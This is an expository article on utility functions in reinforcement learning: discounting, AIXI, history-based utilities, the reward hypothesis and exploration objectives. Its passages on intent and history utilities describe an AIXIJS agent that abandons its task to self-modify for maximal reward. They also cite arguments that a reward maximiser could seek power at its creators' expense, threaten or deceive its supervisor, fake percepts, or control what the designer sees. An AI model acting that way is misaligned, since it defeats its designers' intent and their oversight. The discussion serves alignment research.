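# Utility functions beyond discounted reward: history-based utilities, exploration bonuses and knowledge-seeking agents

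## Agents, histories and discounted reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with learning by trial and error. An agent acts, observes what follows, and receives a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. The standard agent picks actions to maximise the sum of its future rewards, with distant rewards counting for less than near ones. Alternative agents keep most of this formal framework but maximise something else. An agent might maximise a utility function over the entire course of events, learn as much as possible about its surroundings and ignore reward, or seek reward plus a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. Some researchers study such agents because they want learners that keep exploring when reward is rare. Others doubt that a single number supplied from outside can express what people want from a machine.

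### The interaction loop

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The history $h_{<t}$ is the sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ of actions and percepts before step $t$. A policy $\pi$ gives, for every history, a probability for each possible next action. An environment $\nu$ gives, for every history and action, a probability for each possible percept. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses a robot as an example. Its actions are motor commands and data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether a task is finished.

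A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history, which is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each response. Suppose a policy pulls a lever with probability 0.5 at each step, and the environment gives a reward of 1 for a pull with probability 0.8. The probability of a rewarded pull two steps in a row is then $(0.5 \times 0.8)^2 = 0.16$.

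Most work on reinforcement learning assumes a Markov decision process, in which the latest observation contains everything relevant to what happens next. In the general setting, the next percept may depend on the whole past, the same situation may never recur, and there may be traps from which no later action can escape. This setting still makes the strong assumption that the agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. Leike considers this accurate for a chess program but often false for real machines, whose hardware is part of the world they act on.

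The reward has a special role in the percept. Hutter (2000) explains in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* that this is because humans will eventually be the environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".

### Value and the effective horizon

The value of a policy is the reward it can expect from now on, with a weight $\gamma_k$ on the reward at step $k$:

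$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Big], \qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the histories that $\pi$ and $\nu could produce from this point on. The remaining discount $\Gamma_t$ is the total weight on all steps still to come. Dividing by it keeps the value between 0 and 1 whenever the rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an agent that receives reward 1 at every step has value 1 at every time $t$.

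The usual choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_k=\gamma^k$ for some constant $\gamma$ below 1. The effective horizon measures how far ahead an agent effectively looks. It is the smallest number of upcoming steps that contains all but at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight. Under geometric discounting, a fraction $\gamma^k$ of the remaining weight lies beyond the next $k$ steps, so the effective horizon is the smallest $k$ with $\gamma^k\le\varepsilon$.

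| $\gamma$ | Steps holding 95% of the weight | Steps holding 99% | Value of "nothing for ten steps, then 1 for ever" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 | 44 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 459 | 0.90 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 0.99 |

Raising the discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the agent's horizon ten times longer. A planner can ignore everything beyond the horizon and its estimate of a value will be off by at most $\varepsilon$. With the discount $\gamma_k=1/k^2$, by contrast, the horizon grows with the agent's age. At step 100, the agent must look about 900 steps ahead to cover 90% of the remaining discount weight.

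A horizon that is too short changes the task. Hutter describes an environment that consists of one chess game after another and gives a reward only for a win. An agent that maximises only the next reward plays very bad chess, because almost no single move brings a reward.

### Why discounted reward became the default

Paul Samuelson introduced the discounted sum in economics in 1937. An agent that never dies can collect an infinite total reward, and two plans with infinite totals can't be ranked by those totals. Discounting keeps every total finite by multiplying the rewards by weights that have a finite sum.

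The sum is also recursive. Under geometric discounting, the current value is the average of $(1-\gamma)\,r_t+\gamma V'$, where $V'$ is the value one step later. This relation, the Bellman equation, lets a planner work backwards from later values and lets a learner correct its estimates after each step, without waiting for all later rewards.

Geometric discounting also has the less obvious merit of keeping preferences consistent over time. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes how many people prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, yet prefer \$100 today to \$110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward at a delay of $d$ days by $1+\kappa d$, produces this reversal. With $\kappa=0.2$, \$110 in 31 days is worth 15.3 and \$100 in 30 days is worth 14.3, but \$110 tomorrow is worth 91.7, which is less than \$100 today. A geometric discounter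 compares $110\gamma$ with 100 in both cases, so its preference never switches.

Reversals can leave an agent with no reward. In an example from the same paper, an agent can keep waiting or cash in once, and the prize rises the longer it waits, from 2/3 at the second step to 3/4 at the third, approaching 1. An agent that always looks exactly two steps ahead plans at the first step to wait and cash in at the second, but at the second step it reasons the same way and waits again, so it never cashes in. An agent that discounts geometrically with $\gamma=0.9$ cashes in at the third step, while one with $\gamma=0.99$ is indifferent between cashing in at the ninth and the tenth.

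Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent's plans stay consistent in every environment if and only if its later weights are a rescaling of its original ones. If the weights may depend only on the delay, only geometric discounting qualifies, a result that goes back to Robert Strotz in 1955. Weights tied to calendar time, such as $1/k^2$ above, also keep plans consistent. Lattimore and Hutter also mention a philosophical reading of geometric discounting, in which $1-\gamma$ is the agent's chance of dying at each step.

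The discounted sum is easy to compute, and an agent that maximises it will have later preferences that agree with its earlier ones, but neither property makes discounted reward the right account of what anyone wants. The reward hypothesis is the stronger claim that any goal amounts to maximising a cumulative reward.

### Acting in an unknown environment

An agent that knew its environment would only have to plan. An agent that does not know it can keep a list of candidate environments, each with a probability $w(\nu)$, and predict with their average. That average is the Bayesian mixture:

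$$\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\,\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

After each percept, Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's weight by $\nu(e_t)/\xi(e_t)$, the probability the candidate gave the percept divided by the probability the mixture gave it. Candidates that predicted the percept better than average gain weight, and those that predicted it worse lose weight.

Suppose a lever is either generous, paying 1 with probability 0.8, or stingy, paying 1 with probability 0.2, and the agent starts with weight 0.5 on each. The mixture predicts a payment with probability 0.5. If the lever pays, the weight on "generous" becomes $0.5\times0.8/0.5=0.8$, and the predicted chance of another payment rises to 0.68. A second payment raises the weight to 0.94. If a candidate gave probability zero to a percept that the agent then observes, its weight falls to zero permanently. A candidate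 that starts with weight zero also stays there whatever the evidence, so the agent must give every candidate some weight at the outset. The method also assumes that the true environment is one of the candidates.

To make that assumption as weak as possible, Hutter put every computable environment on the list and gave simpler ones more weight. In the later standard form, the starting weight of an environment is $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. An environment whose shortest program is 20 bits long starts with 1/1,024 of the weight of one whose shortest program is 10 bits long. Their weights become equal after ten percepts if the first environment gives each percept twice the probability that the second does. But program length depends on the programming language, and Leike shows that some choices of language make the agent perform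 badly.

AIXI is the policy with the highest value under this mixture. At each step it considers every action, averages over every percept that might follow, then does the same for each later step. No computer can run it, because no program can compute $K$ in general. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, still call it the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. They explain that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simple ones weighted most, but that another agent may well do better in a particular environment. AIXI also cannot represent itself as part of the world, because it is not computable and the mixture includes only computable candidates.

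AIXI is an impractical ideal, but it is useful for comparing objectives because it has no limits on memory or computing time. If a version of AIXI with a different utility function behaves differently, the difference comes from the utility function.

### Uncertainty in bits

Agents that seek knowledge need a measure of it. The entropy of a probability distribution $p$ measures how uncertain it is:

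$$\mathrm{Ent}(p)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A distribution with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 has $-0.8\log_2 0.8-0.2\log_2 0.2\approx0.72$ bits, and a certain outcome has 0 bits.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions over the same possibilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree and positive otherwise. If $p$ is the agent's beliefs after a percept and $q$ is its beliefs before, the divergence measures how far the percept moved those beliefs. The lever's first payment shifted the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2), a divergence of $0.8\log_2 1.6+0.2\log_2 0.4\approx0.28$ bits. The second payment moved them by only 0.12 bits. The order of the arguments matters, since exchanging $p$ and $q$ for the first payment gives 0.32 bits.

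### Exploration and exploitation

An agent's actions determine what it sees. The simplest setting where this is a problem is the multi-armed bandit. At each step the agent pulls one of several levers and receives a reward but no observation, and the reward depends only on the lever just pulled.

Suppose lever A always gives a reward of 0.5, while lever B gives 1 with probability 0.75 and otherwise 0, so B is better on average. A greedy learner that doesn't know these figures tries each lever once, then always pulls the one with the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, the first pull of B gives 0, and the learner returns to A and never tries B again. B's average can also fall below 0.5 after later pulls. If ties go to B, the total probability that the learner ends up on A permanently is 1/3, and it then loses an average of 0.25 per step compared with pulling B.

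Because the greedy strategy fails in this way, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) turns to deliberate exploration. The simplest remedy is to pull a random lever on a fixed fraction of steps. This exploration takes up steps that the learner could use to exploit what it already knows. At a fraction of 10%, half of the random pulls land on A, which lowers the average reward by 0.0125 per step, and this loss continues long after the learner knows that B is better.

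A Bayesian agent makes this trade inside its value calculation. Put the lever that may be generous or stingy next to a safe lever that always pays 0.55. The uncertain lever has an expected payment of 0.5, so an agent that cares only about the next reward takes the safe one. Now consider the plan "try the uncertain lever once, stay with it if it pays, otherwise take the safe lever for good". Its value is

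$$(1-\gamma)\times 0.5+\gamma\times(0.5\times0.68+0.5\times0.55),$$

which is about 0.60 at $\gamma=0.9$, against 0.55 for playing safe. A sufficiently patient agent explores because exploring pays.

Genewein and colleagues contrast AIXI with agents that receive a bonus for novelty itself. AIXI explores only when it expects the result to be useful, and stops once it is certain enough. In some environments it stops exploring too soon. Leike explains that such an agent learns the true value of the policy it follows, but need not learn the value of actions it never takes.

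### Intent, specification and behaviour

An agent's behaviour can differ from what its reward or utility function assigns value to, and both can differ from what the designer wants. In the bandit example, the designer wants high earnings and the reward measures earnings, so intent and specification agree. The greedy learner can still pull the worse lever forever because of a flaw in how it learns.

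*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents in small grid worlds, provides the opposite case. A Bayesian agent searches a maze for a tile that dispenses reward. The maze also contains a tile that lets the agent modify itself so that every later percept carries the maximum reward. The agent searches normally until the self-modification tile comes within its planning horizon of six steps. Then it abandons the search, goes straight to that tile, and afterwards does nothing useful. This behaviour is excellent by the specification, and better planning would only have taken the agent there sooner. The problem is that the reward stood for a task, but the agent could obtain it without doing the task.

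The two failures need different fixes, and fixing one may make the other worse. An exploration bonus can stop the greedy learner from getting stuck on lever A, but it does so by adding novelty to what the agent maximises, and the designer did not want novelty for its own sake.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that choosing better rewards can close the gap between intent and specification for an agent as capable as AIXI. They write that such an agent's drive to maximise expected reward would arguably lead it to seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. They therefore want agents whose utility function the user can specify directly. The agent's goal would then no longer depend on an external reward signal, though someone would still have to specify the utility function correctly.

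## Utilities over whole histories and what reward sums leave out

A history utility is a function $u$ that assigns a number to a complete history. The agent holds this function itself and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, given what has happened so far:

$$V^\pi_{\nu,u}(h_{<t})=\mathbb{E}\big[u(h)\,\big|\,h_{<t}\big].$$

Here $h$ is the complete history, including the future. Wyeth and Hutter define a version of AIXI this way, and its percepts need not contain a reward.

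The discounted sum is the special case $u(h)=\sum_k\gamma_k r_k$. At step $t$, its expected value is

$$\sum_{k<t}\gamma_k r_k+\Gamma_t V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}).$$

The first term contains only rewards the agent has already received, and $\Gamma_t$ is positive and does not depend on the policy. A policy that maximises this expression therefore also maximises the ordinary discounted value.

A discounted agent uses the past only as evidence about what will happen next, but under other history utilities the past can matter in itself. An agent whose goal is to deliver exactly one parcel should stop once it has delivered one, even if the next delivery would look the same as the last. Some utilities over infinite histories have no best policy, but over a finite number of steps a planner can always work backwards from the utilities of complete histories. Later choices also agree with earlier plans, because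 $u$ never changes. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms under which step-by-step planning still works when attitudes to time and risk depend on the past. A central axiom is that the decision maker agrees with their future self once the next state is known.

A history utility is harder to write than a reward signal because, as Heinisch notes in *Universal agents and utility functions*, the designer must know the utility function ahead of time. A supervisor can reward a good meal after tasting it, but the designer of a history utility must specify in advance how to recognise one from sensor data. Heinisch still considers the utility approach safer, because a reward maximiser could threaten or deceive the person who gives the reward. This advantage is only partial, because a history utility takes percepts as its input and an agent may be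 able to fake them.

### A goal that no sum of rewards expresses

Suppose an agent visits place A or place B on each of two steps, and its goal is to visit A exactly once. The histories AB and BA have utility 1, while AA and BB have utility 0. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rewards for the place visited at each step, with any discount already included in $r_2$. The rewards would have to satisfy

$$r_1(A)+r_2(B)=1,\qquad r_1(B)+r_2(A)=1,$$
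$$r_1(A)+r_2(A)=0,\qquad r_1(B)+r_2(B)=0.$$

The top two equations add up to 2 and the bottom two add up to 0, but both totals contain the same four numbers, so no rewards can satisfy all four equations. Requiring only that both successes score higher than both failures doesn't help, because the top total would still have to exceed the bottom one.

A designer could reward only one of the two successful histories, giving 1 for visiting A first and 1 for visiting B second. The best plan is then AB, as intended. But suppose the agent slips on the first step with probability 0.1 and lands in B. Only B is rewarded on the second step, so the agent goes there again and fails, which gives it a 90% success rate. An agent with the history utility would go to A after the slip and succeed every time.

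| History | Utility | Reward for "A first, B second" | Reward that depends on the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| BA | 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| AA | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| BB | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The last column expresses the goal perfectly. It uses a construction from Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Every partial history has a utility, and the reward after each step is the change in utility. These rewards always add up to the utility of the complete history. Bowling and colleagues add that computing them may require a perfect memory of the history.

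Often a much smaller memory is enough. For "exactly once", the agent needs only a counter with the values "none", "one" and "more". Over 30 steps there are more than a billion possible sequences of visits to A and B, but the counter still has only three values. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) treats this kind of memory as a monitor that runs alongside the environment, and proves that an agent can behave optimally by looking only at the current state of the environment and the monitor. A reward that depends on the full sequence would be very hard to learn, which is one reason Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study only Markov rewards. A Markov reward depends only on the latest state, action and next state, so whether a reward is Markov depends on what the designer includes in the state.

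What an agent can pursue depends on who computes its signal, what the signal depends on, and whether the agent's beliefs enter into it, not just on whether the signal is called "reward" or "utility". A supervisor who computes the signal can correct the scores along the way, but the agent may try to influence the supervisor. If the agent computes the signal itself, any mistake in the function remains until someone changes the agent.

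When an agent values information gain, a percept's value depends on how much it changes the agent's beliefs. Those beliefs follow from the agent's prior and its history, so once the prior is fixed, information gain is formally a history utility too. But agents with different priors will value the same history differently. The first payment from the generous-or-stingy lever is worth 0.28 bits to an agent that began with even odds, but only 0.06 bits to one that already gave "generous" a probability of 0.9.

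### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. The hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal the agent receives.

Bowling and colleagues turned this into a mathematical question. They represent a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories, which they call $A$, $B$ and $C$, and they identify five axioms:

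- Completeness: for any $A$ and $B$, the goal ranks one above the other or treats them as equally good.
- Transitivity: if $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $B$ at least as good as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$.
- Independence: mixing $A$ and $B$ with the same probability of $C$ doesn't change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if $B$ lies between $A$ and $C$, some gamble between $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.
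- Temporal $\gamma$-indifference: putting the same event $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, whichever two histories they are.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that the first four axioms are equivalent to maximising the expected value of some utility function. Applied to histories, they yield a history utility. The fifth axiom turns it into a reward sum. In terms of utilities, it requires

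$$u(t\cdot h)-u(t\cdot h')=\gamma(t)\,\big[u(h)-u(h')\big],$$

where $t\cdot h$ is the history $h$ with $t$ placed in front. Let $h'$ be the empty history, with utility 0, and write $r(t)$ for the utility of $t$ alone. The equation becomes $u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)u(h)$, which is a reward now plus a discounted utility later. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward with a discount of this kind can represent a goal if and only if the goal satisfies all five axioms. They also checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

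The goal "visit A exactly once" fails the fifth axiom. In a one-step history, visiting A gives 1 more utility than visiting B, but after an earlier visit to A, it gives 1 less. The multiplier $\gamma(A)$ would therefore have to be −1, which the axiom forbids.

Markov rewards also cannot express caution about total earnings, for a similar reason. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes someone who prefers a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. A history utility equal to the square root of total earnings produces this preference, since the sure amount has utility 2.24 and the gamble has expected utility 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce such a curved function of the total. If the state includes the running total, however, the reward at each step can again be the change in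 utility.

Many different rewards can also express the same preference, so Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to sentences and preferences to their meanings. In their example, a marathon runner also tries to beat the previous day's time. If only improvements are rewarded, the runner does best by repeatedly slowing down and speeding up. An equal penalty for slower days removes that incentive and leaves the original goal intact. A bonus that doesn't cancel out in this way may change what the agent ultimately pursues.

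### Why the discount need not be constant

Bowling and colleagues let the discount vary from one event to another. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, shows why a constant discount may not be enough. An agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths. The low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. With a discount of 0.9, rewards chosen to fit the value of the low path and of several plans that involve jumping down make staying on the high path worth −30 and staying on the middle path worth −20. The middle path then ranks above the high path, when it should rank below it. Pitis proves that every constant discount below 1 fails in this example if the state records only the agent's current path.

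Pitis derives a discount factor from seven axioms that depends on the state and action. It can exceed 1 for a while, as long as the distant future counts for less in the long run. For any constant discount factor, Pitis also constructs a reward function that gives the best policy its correct value but may rank worse policies in the wrong order.

That flaw matters because, as Skalse and Abate point out, learners in complex environments often can't find the best policy, so a reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. A designer who checks only that the intended behaviour is optimal could still get an agent that prefers one failure to another for the wrong reasons.

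### Tasks that allow several behaviours

Abel and colleagues start from tasks instead of axioms. They imagine a designer who wants to convey a task to a learner through a Markov reward. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each type, they prove that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

In one of their examples there are two states and two actions, and Bob should use each action in exactly one state. If both policies that do this were optimal, either action would be a best choice in either state, so the two policies that use the same action in both states would also be optimal. A second example is the instruction "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable. Bowling and colleagues trace the two-state example to the fifth axiom, and adding memory to the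 state can again solve the problem.

To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the 200 sets had no suitable reward. The more the policies in a set differed from one another, the less often a suitable reward existed. The failures therefore aren't confined to specially built examples, though the environments are so small that we can learn little about realistic tasks from the exact proportions.

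Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a known environment or shows that none exists. They tested it on a small grid with a goal and a fire, where moves slip sideways with probability 0.35 and the acceptable policies are extremely cautious near the fire. A learner trained on the algorithm's reward quickly found an acceptable policy, while one trained on the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire learned slightly different behaviour. However, Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them.

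Several reward signals together can express more than a single signal can. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that a list of Markov rewards can single out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. The designer then has to decide how the agent should weigh the rewards against each other.

All these results concern whether a suitable reward exists. When the goal belongs to a designer, Bowling and colleagues apply their axioms to histories of the designer's own observations, which may differ from the agent's. They also give an efficient algorithm for building a reward from the designer's preferences, but it requires consistent answers about gambles between outcomes, which people often don't give. A reward based on the designer's observations can also go wrong if the agent learns to control what the designer sees.

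### Goals outside expected utility

A history utility needs only the first four axioms, but reasonable goals can violate those too. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that the reward hypothesis excludes goals with values that can't be compared or measured on a common scale. For example, someone may have no view on how to trade justice against mercy, which is different from considering them equally good. A single utility function can't represent this lack of a view, because it gives any two options either different values or the same one.

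Absolute priorities violate continuity. Suppose a designer considers any chance of a catastrophe worse than any safe outcome. If a catastrophe subtracts a million points and a risky action adds one, a scalar maximiser will accept a risk of slightly less than one in a million. A larger penalty reduces the risk the maximiser will accept, but not to zero.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, use two numbers instead of one. Their agent first compares the probability of staying safe and considers reward only to break ties. In their example, it gives up a high reward for a safer route, but takes the route with the higher reward when two are equally safe. They extend this to sequences of events, with a vector of rewards at each step.

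The method expresses the stated priority exactly, but few designers may want that priority. Almost any two real actions carry slightly different risks. If the agent could estimate those differences, it would sacrifice any amount of useful work for a negligible gain in safety, and the second number would hardly ever affect its choice.

Independence fails when a goal depends on averages in a nonlinear way. Suppose an agent can earn a point for speed or a point for accuracy, and the designer wants to maximise the smaller of the two expected totals. If the agent always chooses speed or always chooses accuracy, the smaller total is 0. If it chooses by tossing a coin, it gets an expected half point of each, so the smaller total is 0.5. The expected utility of the coin toss is the average of the utilities of its two possible results, so it can't be higher than both. Skalse and Abate prove that one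 Markov reward can replace several only when the goal is equivalent to a fixed weighted sum of them.

They also discuss instructions about what an agent could have done, such as "always be able to return to the start". Two agents might have identical histories even though only one could have turned back. A function of the history alone must give both the same value.

### Spreading visits evenly

Nonlinear objectives are also useful for exploration. An agent that has no task yet might try to visit all states about equally often. The share of discounted time that a policy spends in state $s$ is

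$$d^\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s).$$

These shares add up to 1. The average discounted reward is $\sum_s r(s)d^\pi(s)$ if the reward depends only on the state, so an ordinary reward is a linear function of the shares. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies objectives that can be any function of these frequencies, counted for each combination of state and action. Maximum state entropy is one such objective:

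$$\max_\pi\;-\sum_s d^\pi(s)\log_2 d^\pi(s).$$

Suppose there are two places, A and B. Always staying in A gives a state entropy of 0 bits, and so does always staying in B. An agent that tosses a coin once and then stays in A or B forever spends half its time in each on average, which gives the maximum of 1 bit. State entropy therefore violates independence, so no utility function over histories has an expected value equal to it.

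This matters to someone with a single robot, because the formula gives the coin-tossing robot a perfect score for exploration even though it sees only one of the two places. A designer who wants each robot to see both could measure the entropy of the visits within each history and average the results. That objective is a history utility, and it gives the coin-tossing robot 0 bits and a robot that alternates between the places nearly 1 bit.

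A learner can still use rewards to increase state entropy. If it sets the reward to $-\log_2 d^\pi(s)$ using the current state frequencies, small changes in those frequencies that raise the expected reward also raise entropy. The reward is 2 bits for a state that takes up a quarter of the time and 1 bit for a state that takes up half. Rarer states become more common as the agent visits them more, so the learner has to keep recalculating the reward.

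Many practical systems instead add a bonus for randomness in the agent's choice of action. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0. With a standard version of the bonus, the agent chooses the better action with probability 0.73, and the value of its position is 1.31, which is the average outcome of 0.73 plus the bonus. Independence would require the value to equal the average outcome.

In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) resolves the conflict by applying independence only to chance events outside the agent's control. When the agent chooses, having options can add value. Further axioms determine the probability of each action and how much value the options add. One of them requires an action's probability to depend only on how much value the agent would lose without it. Pitis acknowledges that this assumption is strong and that much of the result depends on it.

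The bonus rewards even redundant actions. If an agent has one button worth 1 and receives an identical second button, the value of its position rises to 1.69, although it can't achieve anything new. Pitis accepts that the axioms fit such cases poorly. A designer who uses the bonus only to help a system learn may not want the finished agent to value extra options for their own sake.

### The triviality objection

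History utilities are so flexible that saying an agent maximises one may tell us nothing. Take any deterministic policy $\pi$ and define

$$u_\pi(h)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if every action in }h\text{ is the one }\pi\text{ prescribes,}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The policy $\pi$ achieves the highest possible utility in every environment. A robot that only spins on the spot perfectly maximises the utility "1 if I have always turned left".

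The same trick works with Markov rewards. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) describes a reward of +1 when the agent takes the action that a chosen policy prescribes in the current state, and −1 otherwise. If a goal is just a policy of this kind, the reward hypothesis is trivially true.

The AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo raised this objection to coherence arguments. According to those arguments, inconsistent choices leave an agent worse off, so capable agents will come to behave as if they maximised a utility function. Shah and Ngo argue that the spinning robot already behaves this way, so the conclusion doesn't imply that an agent will pursue anything in the world. Designers face a related problem, because history utilities can express every deterministic policy, including the harmful ones. Replacing rewards with utilities therefore lets them specify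 more goals but doesn't make a good one easier to find.

One reply is to define goals before looking at any behaviour. Bowling and colleagues argue that if a policy defines the goal, pursuing the goal requires little intelligence beyond carrying out the policy. In their framework, a goal ranks histories without reference to an environment, and the agent has to work out how to obtain good ones. This makes sense for a designer who states the goal in advance. But an observer who sees only the agent's behaviour can't tell which ranking the agent is pursuing, and $u_\pi$ remains a possible answer.

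Another reply is to allow only simple utilities. Suppose an agent makes 20 binary choices and receives a binary observation between each choice and the next. An arbitrary policy takes about a million bits to write down, and its $u_\pi$ takes about as many. The utility "count the green lights" takes one line. If that line, together with a description of the environment, predicts all the agent's choices, it explains something that $u_\pi$ doesn't. But description length depends on the language here too, and there is no agreed threshold for "simple". Abel and Ho observe that accounts of preferences have paid little attention to description length.

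Restricting utilities to outcomes also gives some content to the claim that an agent maximises a utility. Suppose an agent can press a left or right button, one of which lights a red lamp and the other a green lamp. The wiring varies, but the agent can see it. If utility depends only on the colour, an agent that always presses left can be a maximiser only if red and green are equally good. An agent that always presses whichever button lights the green lamp could be pursuing green.

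The restriction works only if the description of outcomes omits enough detail. If an outcome includes the wiring as well as the colour, a utility can favour red under one wiring and green under the other, and the agent that always presses left is again a perfect maximiser.

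## When a history utility can be maximised, and what happens if the history ends

A history utility may have no policy that maximises it. Wyeth and Hutter show that if the utility is continuous, a version of AIXI that uses it always has an optimal policy. To extend AIXI to history utilities, they also have to assign a value to histories that stop partway. The usual definition of AIXI already assigns one, but small changes to the rewards can make that choice dangerous.

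### What continuity demands

A utility function $u$ is continuous if a long enough initial part of any infinite history nearly determines the history's utility. More exactly, for every infinite history $h$, the highest and lowest utilities among histories that share its first $n$ steps must both approach $u(h)$ as $n$ grows. A discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1 is continuous because rewards beyond the effective horizon hardly affect it.

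The utility for the goal "deliver exactly one parcel, ever" is not continuous. However long the agent has gone since its first delivery, a second could still reduce the utility from 1 to 0. A deadline fixes this, because a utility that depends only on the first thousand steps is always continuous. But the agent then has no reason to avoid delivering a second parcel at step 1,001.

Wyeth and Hutter's proof that a best policy exists follows an earlier one by Lattimore and Hutter for discounted rewards. The agent has finitely many actions and percepts, so it can behave in finitely many ways during the first $n$ steps. Some sequence of policies has values that approach the supremum, the smallest number that no policy's value exceeds. Infinitely many of these policies must agree on the first step, infinitely many of those must also agree on the second, and so on. This shared behaviour defines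 a limiting policy, whose value equals the supremum by continuity.

Their counterexample shows how the argument can fail. An agent can wait or act, and the first time it acts, at step $t$, it receives an undiscounted reward of $1-1/t$ and nothing afterwards. Acting is worth 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Acting one step later is always better, so no policy is best. As $t$ grows, the utility of the policy "act at step $t$" approaches 1, but the policies converge to "never act", which has utility 0. An agent that picked step 100 and stuck to it would fall only 0.01 short of the upper bound of 1, but one that reconsiders at every step never acts, like the agent in Lattimore and Hutter's example that never cashes in.

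Hutter describes a similar agent in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. It can take $l$ days of holiday after $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of work, and it is rewarded only on holiday. With a lifetime of 110 days, the agent does best by working for 10 days and resting for 100. With a longer lifetime, it works longer first, and with an infinite lifetime, it works for ever and its total reward is 0. Discounting removes the incentive to delay for ever.

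Continuity guarantees an optimal policy but is not necessary for one. The goal "press the button at some point" is not continuous, because however long the agent has waited, it may still press the button or never press it, but pressing it immediately is optimal. Wyeth and Hutter warn, however, that goals about only the infinitely distant future often have no optimal policy.

With finitely many actions and percepts, a continuous utility is also bounded. Without a bound, expected utility can fail to converge, as de Blanc (2009) shows in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*. Suppose utility is the number of green lights before the first red one, or zero if no red light ever comes. An agent that gives every computable environment some probability must consider short programs that produce enormous numbers of green lights. A 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million, but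 it can describe an environment with far more than a million green lights. de Blanc proves that infinitely many such environments each add at least 1 to the expected utility. Every policy's expected utility is therefore infinite or undefined, so the agent has no basis for choosing between policies.

### Probability that goes missing

AIXI's candidate environments are programs, and a program can stop producing percepts, for example by entering an endless loop. No algorithm can identify every program that will do this, so AIXI has to keep them all on its list. As a result, its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the semimeasure loss:

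$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t)=1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

Suppose the mixture assigns probability 0.6 to a green light and 0.2 to a red light. There are at least two ways to interpret the missing 0.2.

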